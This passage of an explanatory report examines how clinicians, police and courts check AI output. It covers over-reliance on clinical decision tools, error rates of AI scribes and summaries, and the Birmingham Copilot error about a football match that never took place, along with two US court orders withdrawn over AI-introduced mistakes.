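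Penda's hidden checks could help to show whether a green result makes clinicians less careful. Researchers could take visits where the first check was green and compare clinicians who saw the green tick with those who did not. More errors among those who saw it would suggest that it made them less careful. Selecting visits by the last check would not work, because in the group with the tool, the green ones include visits that clinicians had corrected after an alert.

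In the trial, clinicians with the tool classified 50% of eligible patients as at risk of diabetes, compared with 54% for clinicians without it. Those with the tool may have relied on it to bring up diabetes risk. Agweyu and colleagues suggest instead that the tool had helped to identify some of these patients as already having diabetes. The difference could also be due to chance, since the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for how many they tested.

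### Reviewing a decision or suggesting one

The diagnostic assistant that Cusacovich and colleagues tested in Spain gives its advice earlier, before the doctor settles on a diagnosis. It listens to the consultation and keeps updating an on-screen list of likely diagnoses, with brief reasons and suggested questions and examinations.

In the simulation, GPT-4o played patients with conditions chosen to be difficult, and doctors could name up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, doctors named the right diagnosis in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. They listed it first in 57% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistant may therefore be better at helping doctors include the right diagnosis than at helping them rank it first. Doctors could not consult any other references, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in practice.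 At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Doctors agreed with the assistant's wrong suggestions about 17 percentage points more often when they could see the suggestions than when the software hid them. This is the possible sign of over-reliance described earlier. Doctors saw a wrong suggestion in 51 consultations, so the assistant may have misled them in eight or nine. With so few consultations, the true effect could be zero or about twice as large.

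A tool that reviews decisions should be less likely to cause this kind of commission error, because the clinician has already written down a judgement, as in the judgement-first experiments. If the tool misses a mistake, the patient is no worse off than without it, provided the clinician is just as careful. AI Consult only partly fits this description, because it checks the complaint and the notes before the clinician enters a diagnosis, and the yellow signal Njeri received changed what she examined.

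A model that reviews a clinician's decision may simply endorse it, as the first version of Penda's tool sometimes did. The Spanish assistant never received the doctor's diagnosis, although the doctor's questions affected the information it received. A reviewer's advice also arrives when changing course takes more effort, which may be one reason clinicians in Nairobi followed so much of it only in part. An assistant that suggests questions while the doctor is still questioning the patient avoids this timing problem.

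The two tools also differ in how easily an organisation can monitor reliance. AI Consult's logs can include the clinician's entry before and after an alert, so Penda could have experts judge a sample and calculate how often clinicians gave up sound decisions or kept bad ones. With the Spanish assistant, there is no earlier decision to compare, so the researchers needed consultations where the suggestions were hidden.

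These studies don't show which timing is better, because they used different patients, clinicians and outcomes. A direct test would give clinicians the same advice, some of it wrong, on the same cases, either before or after they entered a diagnosis. It should include easy cases, since the Spanish doctors seemed to gain most from the assistant on the hardest cases and did slightly worse with it on the easiest.

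If that pattern holds, a clinic could review every entry automatically and offer suggestions only on request. Clinicians using Penda's first version rarely asked for help when they felt sure, but the automatic review would still check their entries for mistakes.

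## Chatbot summaries for hospital specialists

The tools in Nairobi and Spain advised clinicians on cases they were already handling. PreA, a chatbot that two Chinese hospitals tested in 2025, interviews patients before they see a specialist. It then gives the specialist a report with many of the facts of the case as well as a suggested diagnosis. In a randomised trial, specialists with the report finished visits faster and found it helpful. The researchers found no signs that doctors were simply adopting what the chatbot wrote, but their test could easily have missed such signs.

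Ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, raise a similar problem. Official guidance relies on doctors to check these drafts, but there is little evidence on how well they do it.

### The PreA trial

Many patients in China go straight to a hospital without seeing a family doctor, so specialists often meet them with no referral. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA as a substitute for the missing referral. Patients answer its questions by voice or text for about three and a half minutes. PreA then writes a report with the patient's history, suggested tests and treatment, and up to three possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each.

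The analysis covers 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in 24 fields. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone (691), use it with help from staff (689) or not use it (689). When a patient did not use it, the specialist received a report with only the patient's age and sex.

| | PreA, used alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Doctor's rating of how much the report helped coordinate care (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
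| Patient's rating of how easy communication was (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

Help from staff made no significant difference, which suggests that most patients could manage PreA alone.

Consultations were 76 seconds (28.7%) shorter with PreA. But before each consultation, doctors spent about 15 seconds reading a PreA report, compared with four for the control report, so the net saving was about 65 seconds.

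The coordination score is weaker evidence because the trial compared PreA's detailed report with one that contained only age and sex. Such a report can hardly help a specialist, so doctors were almost certain to rate PreA's higher. The trial did not measure whether diagnoses were correct or patients recovered. Visits may have been shorter because doctors could skip routine questions, or because they skipped important ones.

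After their shifts, 72 of the 111 specialists rated PreA useful for their decisions. Of these, 63 named its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features. When wrong, those suggestions are also the part of the report most likely to mislead a doctor.

### Looking for over-reliance in doctors' notes

Before the trial, Tao and colleagues planned a four-step check for over-reliance. They reasoned that if doctors were adopting the chatbot's assessments, notes by doctors who had read a PreA report should differ from other notes.

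1. The researchers randomly selected 576 notes from visits with a PreA report and 300 from visits without one.
2. A medical language model converted each note into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. The researchers used two-thirds of the notes to train a classifier, a program that learns to tell the two groups apart.
4. The classifier then guessed which group each of the remaining notes came from.

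They scored the guesses with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of PreA notes the classifier identified correctly, FP is the number of other notes it wrongly labeled as PreA notes, and FN is the number of PreA notes it missed. The classifier scored 0.57 out of a possible 1, which was not significantly better than chance.

The classifier did about as well as random guessing, which would score above 0.5 here because the groups differ in size. If the last third contained 192 PreA notes and 100 others, flipping a coin for each note would, on average, identify 96 PreA notes, miss 96 and mislabel 50 of the others, for an F1 of 192 ÷ (192 + 50 + 96), or 0.57.

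The researchers also found no significant differences in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments. They call the classifier's result "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

### What the test could miss

The result makes large-scale copying unlikely, but copying was already difficult in this trial because specialists read the report on the patient's phone and could not paste it into their notes. A doctor who accepted the chatbot's diagnosis without thinking would still have typed it in their own words.

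A more basic problem is that the classifier compares groups of notes, whereas over-reliance harms individual patients. Suppose PreA suggests migraine for a patient who has something more dangerous, and the doctor agrees. The word "migraine" in the note wouldn't reveal the error, because many patients do have migraines. Such cases may also be rare. If PreA's report were wrong for 5% of patients and doctors followed the wrong reports half the time, the error would affect about 14 of the 576 notes, including only about five of the notes the classifier had to label.

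Omissions are even harder to detect. If PreA omits a patient's blood thinner, the doctor may assume the history is complete and not ask. The note then looks like most others, which don't mention blood thinners either. Before the trial, the researchers tested a version of PreA with extra training on recordings of local consultations. It left out recommended parts of the history, as local clinicians often did, and the researchers chose not to use it. Doctors used to such histories might not have noticed the gaps.

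Many of the notes were also incomplete. In roughly a quarter to a third of cases, depending on the topic, the doctor had written nothing the researchers could compare with the report.

The test also cannot separate good influence from bad, because doctors' notes should have changed even if PreA had helped them find diagnoses they would otherwise have missed. Either the report had little effect on decisions, despite what 72 specialists said, or the test was not sensitive enough to detect the effect. The researchers could check the test's sensitivity by altering some of the control notes to match what a chatbot would have suggested, and counting how many they had to change before the classifier detected a difference.

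A separate comparison of PreA's reports with doctors' notes is just as ambiguous. When the doctor had recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with PreA's more than 90% of the time, but the doctors may have either followed the report or reached the same conclusion independently. A fourth group of patients, who used PreA but whose doctors never saw the report, would help to distinguish these explanations, as the hidden suggestions did in the Spanish simulation.

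### What a doctor must do before signing a scribe's note

A specialist who doubts a PreA report can ask the patient, whereas a scribe's draft usually arrives after the conversation, so the doctor has to check it from memory.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes users "responsible and accountable" for the accuracy of what they add to the record. They must check the notes every time they use a scribe, soon enough for "a meaningful review", and correct any mistakes before adding the text to the record. Once a professional has signed off the summary, the organisation can delete the recording and transcript unless it needs them to monitor the tool.

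NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to train staff and audit notes, and lists over-reliance among the risks to mitigate.

The doctor's check can also affect whether the law treats the software as a medical device. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, some AI scribes that only transcribe, summarise or draft text for a clinician to review do not count as medical devices. For these products, the clinician's review has to provide some of the protection that device regulation would otherwise give.

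Other countries rely on the same safeguard. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents, 13 of them specifically about scribes. Those 13 treat checking by clinicians as the main protection against errors, but most give little detail on how to check or how long it should take. Ontario's privacy commissioner is more specific, requiring software to flag unreviewed text and prevent its disclosure. Atiku recommends that guidance define a reasonable check and set aside time for it.

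### How often scribes invent or omit things

AI scribes seem to leave things out more often than they make things up, though the rates depend heavily on who assesses the drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes in summer 2024. They found omissions in 18% of drafts, invented content in 11.5%, and errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected in 5.3%. The true rate of omissions was probably higher, because physicians could report only what they remembered.

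Error rates look much lower when counted per sentence. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites an evaluation that found an invention rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. But if each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being invented, and the errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one invented sentence.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, mostly in August 2026. AI models proposed possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute them. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one error that the panel did not refute. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold an important treatment.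 Two of the scribes described physical examinations that could not have happened, because the consultations were by telephone.

Omissions made up 23% of the errors in this audit, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier ones. Different counting methods could explain much of this gap. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict reviewing instruction with a lenient one, the reviewing model accepted 79.0% of proposed errors, up from 9.3%. A hospital that compares two vendors' error rates therefore needs to know how each vendor counted errors.

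Summaries of long records may have more omissions than notes on one conversation. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed lists of possible omissions in 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Twenty-four of the summaries had at least one omission that both clinicians considered clinically meaningful.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Clinicians differ widely in how much they edit AI drafts. In the Davis pilot, the median draft had 9% of its words changed, and 14.9% of drafts had no edits at all. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In a 2026 survey of British general practitioners, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of scribe users said they corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, many clinicians either edit heavily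 or use the scribe only for the sections they consider reliable.

This evidence doesn't show how many errors reviewers catch, since a draft left unedited may have been correct or may not have been read. *From authoring to editing*, which proposes training for junior doctors, concludes that published studies don't show that reviewers are good at checking drafts, or even that they check them.

In a small experiment reported in *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to look for important content missing from AI-written summaries. Over 75 reviews, clinicians working without help found 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review. They had the source and knew what to look for, so a busy doctor would probably find fewer. An AI model labelled what counted as an omission, though its labels mostly matched clinicians' judgments.

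In about half of the reviews, software marked source sentences that the summary had probably left out. In those reviews, the clinician or the software pointed out 79.0% of the omissions, and the work took about as long as it did without the software. But the edited summaries improved by similar amounts with and without the software, as measured by an automated check. Pointing out an omission may not be enough to get it corrected.

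Having another model check the draft is not yet a good alternative. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed single facts from notes and asked models to score both versions. Across eight task setups, the models gave the incomplete note a lower score only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. They recognised added or altered facts 79% to 94% of the time. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, but even then they flagged at most 36.9% of incomplete notes.

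People may not have the same weakness. The paper cites an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual mistakes.

### How checking uses up the time saved

A doctor who knows the patient can often judge a recommendation quickly. If a model suggests penicillin, the doctor only has to know or look up whether the patient is allergic. But when a doctor reads a summary instead of the record, the summary may leave out the facts they need to make that judgement.

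In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of about seven minutes to read a simulated patient record. Suppose a specialist has a record that takes that long to read and a summary that takes one minute. The summary contains 12 statements, and finding the source of each takes ten seconds.

| What the specialist does | Time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
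| Reads the record without a summary | 7 minutes | None |
| Reads only the summary | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Reads the summary and finds the source of every statement | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Reads the summary and then the whole record | 8 minutes | Loses 1 minute |

Specialists who find the sources would catch an invented statement and still save four minutes. Only the last option would reveal any omission, and it takes longer than working without a summary.

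Two quicker checks would give less protection. The specialist could trace every statement and also read the full record for one patient in five. This would take 4.4 minutes per patient on average and show how often the summaries omit something important, but it would not catch omissions for the other four patients. Searching every record for allergies, blood thinners and outstanding test results would cover all patients, but it would catch only omissions of those items.

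Software that flags likely omissions may not avoid the problem. On the three sets of longer documents that Bedi and colleagues tested, the software had to show reviewers 62% to 72% of the source sentences to meet its target for catching omissions.

In practice, summaries may save too little time to allow much checking. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* reports that clinicians at one American health system spent 3 minutes 4 seconds per visit reviewing records after it introduced AI summaries, down from 3 minutes 22 seconds. Over 20 visits, that saves six minutes, which is not enough to check one summary against a record that takes seven minutes to read. The study compared the same clinicians before and after, so something other than the summaries may have caused the drop.

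Checking a scribe's note against its source takes even longer, because the doctor has to replay the consultation. Replaying a 15-minute consultation probably takes longer than writing the note. Doctors therefore rely on memory, which fades. In the Davis pilot, they assessed their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit.

An omission that this check misses can become permanent. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that people and other AI tools copy and summarise signed notes, so a small error can spread through a patient's record. If a scribe leaves out a drug and the hospital deletes the recording, a specialist who later reads the entire record still won't find the drug. Hospitals could keep a random sample of recordings long enough to audit the signed notes against them, which NHS England's guidance allows.

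## Unchecked drafts in a police report and two court orders

A doctor checking an AI scribe's note can at least compare it with their own memory of the visit. But in October 2025, police in Birmingham, England, gave local officials a report about football matches elsewhere that included one that had never taken place. The force had got the nonexistent match from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Earlier that year, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained errors and that their staff had used AI to prepare.

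### The order of events in Birmingham

The Birmingham club Aston Villa was due to host Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The city's safety advisory group, which includes the council and police, considered whether to admit away fans. West Midlands Police recommended admitting none.

Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, reconstructed what happened in a letter to the home secretary on 14 January 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). He drew on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the group's meetings, and called his views preliminary.

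| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | West Midlands Police ask Dutch police about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
| 7 October | Officers brief the group orally |
| 10 October | A senior commander sends the group's chair a letter with inaccurate statements about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | After another oral briefing, the group confirms its advice to admit no Maccabi fans |
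| 24 October | The group meets for a fresh review, for which police have written a report citing the match that never took place |
| 6 November | Aston Villa play Maccabi without away fans |

Cooke found the first oral briefing broadly accurate, and the second did not repeat the errors in the letter of 10 October. The false match cannot have persuaded the group on 16 October, because police first cited it eight days later. News reports often obscure this timing. For example, the headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* puts the error "behind" the decision to ban the fans.

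AI may still have affected the original advice. The MPs' report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) found that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search. Cooke also thought that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend. That is reasonable for the claims in the letter, but whether it is also true of the false match depends on when someone ran the search, which is unclear.

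### Eight inaccuracies and their sources

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in London in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200; the force's own records said about 2,000 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
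| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
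| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer had hearing loss |

Cooke attributed only the West Ham match to Copilot, because one interviewee had told the inspectors clearly that it came from a Copilot search. The Home Affairs Committee had seen confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query, but it did not say which ones. Copilot may therefore account for several of the eight.

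It probably does not account for all of them. The letter of 10 October gave 2,000 officers for Amsterdam, and two weeks later the report gave 5,000. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs that the higher figure was a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers to the force, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. A person could easily have made this mistake without software.

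All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder look worse or the fans more dangerous. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all seven going that way would be 1 in 128. But the errors were not independent, since several may have come from one source, and Cooke may have listed the most serious ones. Even so, the pattern fits his finding of confirmation bias, which the inspectorate defines as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming existing beliefs (Jacques, 2026, *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*). Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism or malign intent had influenced the officers.

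### Which checks failed

Looking up West Ham's fixtures would have shown within a minute that the match was false. The team played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening, in a different competition.

The force had specialists who should have checked such claims. British police normally grade intelligence by how reliable its source is and how the source knows it. To grade the West Ham claim, an officer would have had to ask where it came from. But Cooke found that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report, and that some of its material had not gone through the force's intelligence structure. As a result, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on.

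Senior officers' approval did not make up for this. The officer in charge of the operational plan wrote the report, and Cooke found that the most senior level of the force appeared to have approved it. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody initially told Guildford about it. A senior officer who approved the report may have assumed that the match came from police records.

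The safety advisory group was the last check. Its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The MPs criticised the group for not challenging the police enough, since much of what happened in Amsterdam was on the public record. That criticism is fair for the claims about Amsterdam, but its members had good reason to assume that the police had at least checked which matches had taken place. An outside review by the UK Football Policing Unit, dated 21 October, came too early to help because the report was not yet finished.

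The force was also slow to find out what had gone wrong. On 1 December Guildford told MPs that the false match came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and the match had come from a Google search. He corrected this on 12 January, 80 days after the group had received the report. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. But it understood that by 6 January others in the force had disclosed the use of AI, and it criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

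Better records would have shortened this delay. Cooke criticised the force's record keeping in general, and an officer had thrown away his handwritten notes of the meeting with the Dutch police. If the researcher had saved the Copilot query and answer with the report, staff could have found the source before Guildford first appeared in front of MPs.

### How much of the failure was automation bias

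Automation bias means favouring a machine's output over other evidence, so whether these cases show it depends on what other evidence people had. The officer behind the false match may have had some. According to Computing, Guildford told MPs that an officer had searched football intelligence systems, found nothing, and then "basically Googled". Guildford later accepted that the match had come from Copilot. If the rest of his account is right, the officer favoured Copilot's answer over police systems that had no record of the match. That would be a clear commission error, although the officer could have thought the police systems were incomplete.

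The claim about the river contradicted official Dutch reports that the force had assessed. In those reports, the person thrown into the water was a Maccabi fan, apparently attacked by members of a pro-Palestinian group. If the claim came from Copilot, someone accepted it over better evidence in the force's own files, which is automation bias. If an officer misread or misremembered the Dutch reports, the error was human, and confirmation bias could explain it. The committee's findings are consistent with either explanation.

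If the people who approved the report did not know that any of it came from AI, they were trusting their colleagues. A course on automation bias would not have made them more suspicious, but a label of the kind the US Marine Corps requires might have.

The two biases can also reinforce each other. Someone who expects trouble may ask a leading question and get an answer that supports their view, much as people's mistakes carried over into the model's advice in the experiment by Koyuturk and colleagues. The wording of the police queries is not public, but it would help show whether this happened. An experiment could separate the biases by giving officers false AI answers, some that support their assessment of a crowd and some that contradict it. Officers with automation bias would tend to accept both kinds, while those with only confirmation bias would mainly accept the answers that supported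 their assessment.

On the evidence so far, automation bias probably contributed less to the failure than the headlines suggest. The force spoke only to Dutch police, although Maccabi had played more recently in other countries, and it recommended the ban before consulting the local Jewish community. Both choices made it less likely to hear evidence against its view, and neither involved Copilot. Copilot may have supplied false details for a case that officers had already begun to make.

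### What guidance applied to the police

In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council adopted a covenant committing British forces to AI use that is lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. These principles are meant for a whole force and offer little practical help to a researcher reading an answer from Copilot.

The normal process for intelligence was more useful here. It called for validating claims whether they came from an informant, a newspaper or a chatbot, so it would probably have caught the false match if officers had followed it. A new rule about AI was therefore not strictly necessary to prevent this error, but it might have helped people realise that a Copilot answer needs the same validation as other intelligence.

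Guildford retired in January 2026. The JC reported that his temporary successor, Scott Green, turned Copilot off across the force and told a public meeting that AI would stay off "until we have got guidelines in place". This made sense as an immediate response because nobody yet knew how widely staff had used the tool. But if the original use was already unauthorised, the technical block was the only new restriction, since a written ban would have added little.

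Staff can still encounter AI output when Copilot is blocked. James Arrowsmith, a lawyer who advises local authorities on AI and whom Jacques quotes, said that AI has crept into organisations through search engines and browser plug-ins. An ordinary web search can now return an AI-written answer, which weakens Guildford's distinction between using AI and using Google. Staff need to know that they have to open the source behind such an answer before relying on it.

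The inspectorate made broader recommendations in its final report. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) summarised the report in September.

| Who has to act | What the inspectorate recommended |
|---|---|
| College of Policing, which sets professional standards | Update its guidance on managing intelligence to cover AI |
| Chief constables | Put robust quality checks around intelligence products and risk assessments made with AI |
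| UK Resilience Academy, which trains emergency planners | Publish revised guidance for safety advisory groups by the end of 2026, telling members and event organisers to declare their use of AI and always have a person verify its output |

The duty to declare AI use most directly addresses what went wrong in Birmingham, because the next reader then knows which claims to check. But it depends on the honesty of the person who used the tool, and someone who broke a rule by using AI has a reason to keep quiet. A force that wants staff to declare their AI use may therefore have to permit some of it.

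A duty to verify has a different weakness. A person can tick a box to say they have checked a draft when they have not, just as a senior officer can approve a report without checking it. Requiring the writer to attach a source from outside the AI tool to every factual claim would be more useful. For a football match, this could be the competition's fixture list, and the writer of the West Ham claim could not have found any such source.

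The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), announced on 25 November, will examine how police forces use new technology and whether it delivers the benefits they intended.

### The conduct investigation and the Derbyshire allegations

Cooke inspected the force as a whole and did not judge individual officers' conduct. That is the job of the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which began an investigation in January 2026. On 26 August it said it had notified five people that it was investigating their conduct. By then its investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence.

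The IOPC sees an indication that Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member may have committed gross misconduct. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. It is investigating whether the senior officer, who led work on the 24 October report, failed to ensure the report was accurate, and whether Guildford failed to ensure proper scrutiny. It is also investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The IOPC has made no findings and stressed that the notices do not necessarily mean disciplinary proceedings will follow.

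The IOPC said the report of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". That description fits the fresh review, after which the ban stayed in place, but not the advice of 16 October, which came before the report. The difference could matter to the people under investigation, because an error that led to a ban is more serious than one that helped defend it afterwards.

If the allegations are true, three people shared responsibility for the error. The researcher could have caught it by checking the answer, the author by asking for its source, and the chief constable by insisting on validation. Guidelines that simply make "the user" responsible for AI output do not specify who the user is when one person runs the search, another writes the report and a third approves it.

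The IOPC is also investigating a senior detective in Derbyshire, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). The detective allegedly used Copilot to make policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and allegedly entered sensitive case information into it. The Derbyshire force had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, but had barred staff from entering operational, sensitive or personal data. As of October 2026, the IOPC had made no finding.

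In what appears to be a separate case, Derbyshire Police began a criminal investigation into whether an officer had used AI to create evidence. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported in June that no one had been arrested.

The allegations about the detective raise a problem that approval rules alone cannot solve. Summarising a case file is an approved task, but a summary that emphasises certain risks can come close to determining the decision. A written justification also looks the same whether the detective asked Copilot to tidy the wording of their own reasoning or to supply the reasons. Detectives could briefly record their own reasons before opening Copilot, so that a supervisor could see what it had added.

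### Two US court orders

In the summer of 2025, lawyers in two US federal cases noticed errors in judges' orders. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the two judges to explain and published their replies in October.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion on 30 June in a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company pointed out that the opinion misstated the outcomes of some cases and included quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. Neals withdrew it on 23 July. He told Grassley that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone.

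On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law. Wingate replaced it within days. He told Grassley that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a drafting assistant to pull together public information from the court file.

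| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | Law school intern | Law clerk |
| Tool and purpose | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, for drafting |
| Skipped step | Review of the draft before the court released it | Several levels of review, including citation checks |
| New rule | A written ban on generative AI in research and drafting, replacing a spoken one | A second clerk reviews every draft independently, and staff attach printed copies of the cited cases |

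Both judges said the court had published an early draft by mistake, though they had an obvious interest in presenting the errors as slips in procedure. If so, these cases are almost no evidence of how well judges and clerks catch AI errors, because the normal review never took place. In Birmingham, senior officers apparently approved the report without catching the error. A court that skips its review needs a way to stop unreviewed drafts from leaving the office, whereas a police force whose review misses errors needs to change what its reviewers check.

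Neals's written ban is clearer than a spoken one, and interns can no longer claim they hadn't heard of it. But he said the intern had broken the policy already in place, and a ban doesn't help a reviewer spot a draft that breaks it.

Wingate's rule works even if nobody admits to using AI, because a clerk who has to print every cited case will discover any that don't exist. To catch a false quotation, someone would also have to compare the printouts with the draft. The printouts would not help with wrongly named parties, which the second clerk would have to check against the court file. The same accident could happen again if the court can still publish a draft before the second clerk has seen it. The simplest protection is probably to let staff file an order only after the judge has signed a final version and a clerk has confirmed the citation check.

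The federal judiciary issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, after both orders. Robert Conrad, the director of the courts' administrative office, described it to Grassley. The guidance allows judges and staff to use AI, but recommends that they independently verify all its output and states that they are accountable for the work. It also cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It suggests that judges and staff consider whether to disclose AI use, and encourages courts to write their own policies.

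This guidance might not have prevented either error, because its advice to verify everything repeats what both judges already expected of their staff. Neals had a stricter rule, and Wingate's chambers required citation checks. Local policies could add more by specifying who checks each citation, against what source, and what must be complete before a judge issues an order.

The courts had one advantage over the advisory group in Birmingham, because each side in a lawsuit has a lawyer with a strong reason to look for mistakes in an order that goes against their client. Nobody represented the Maccabi fans in the group's meetings, and the police report was not public. Errors in the report came to light in November, after *The Sunday Times* obtained a copy and asked the Dutch police about it. A public body that relies on confidential AI-assisted reports could assign someone to argue the other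 side before it decides.

### What incidents can and cannot prove about guidelines

A single incident can show that a kind of failure is possible, as the Birmingham case showed that approval by a senior officer may not catch an invented fact. Investigators with access to drafts and messages can also find out which control was missing, and this is hard to learn from a laboratory experiment.

Incidents are much weaker evidence of how often AI causes errors or whether a guideline reduces them. The number of reports that West Midlands staff prepared with Copilot is unknown, as is the number of errors that someone corrected in time. Errors that people catch rarely make the news. TechSpot mentions an exception from Utah, where someone noticed an error in an AI-written police report before it was submitted. The software had picked up the sound of a Disney film, and the report stated that an officer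 had turned into a frog. This hardly proves that human review works, because few errors are so easy to spot.

Counting known incidents can even make better guidelines look worse. Suppose two police forces each write 1,000 reports with AI.

| | Force without audits | Force with audits |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with a serious error | 20 | 8 |
| Errors that come to light | 1 | 6 |
| Errors that stay hidden | 19 | 2 |

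The force with audits has less than half as many errors but six times as many known incidents. Derbyshire police referred the detective to the IOPC after an internal review of the detective's AI use. A force that never reviews AI use will have fewer cases to refer.

Hindsight can also make a missing check seem more effective than it would have been. Involving the intelligence commander would very likely have exposed the West Ham match as invented, because one search would have been enough. It might not have corrected the claim that fans targeted Muslim communities, which exaggerated real events and matched what officers already believed. West Midlands Police could test this by giving its intelligence staff a practice report that mixes both kinds of error with accurate claims. If staff caught the invented event but missed the exaggerations, the force would know that sending reports through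 the intelligence structure solves only part of the problem.
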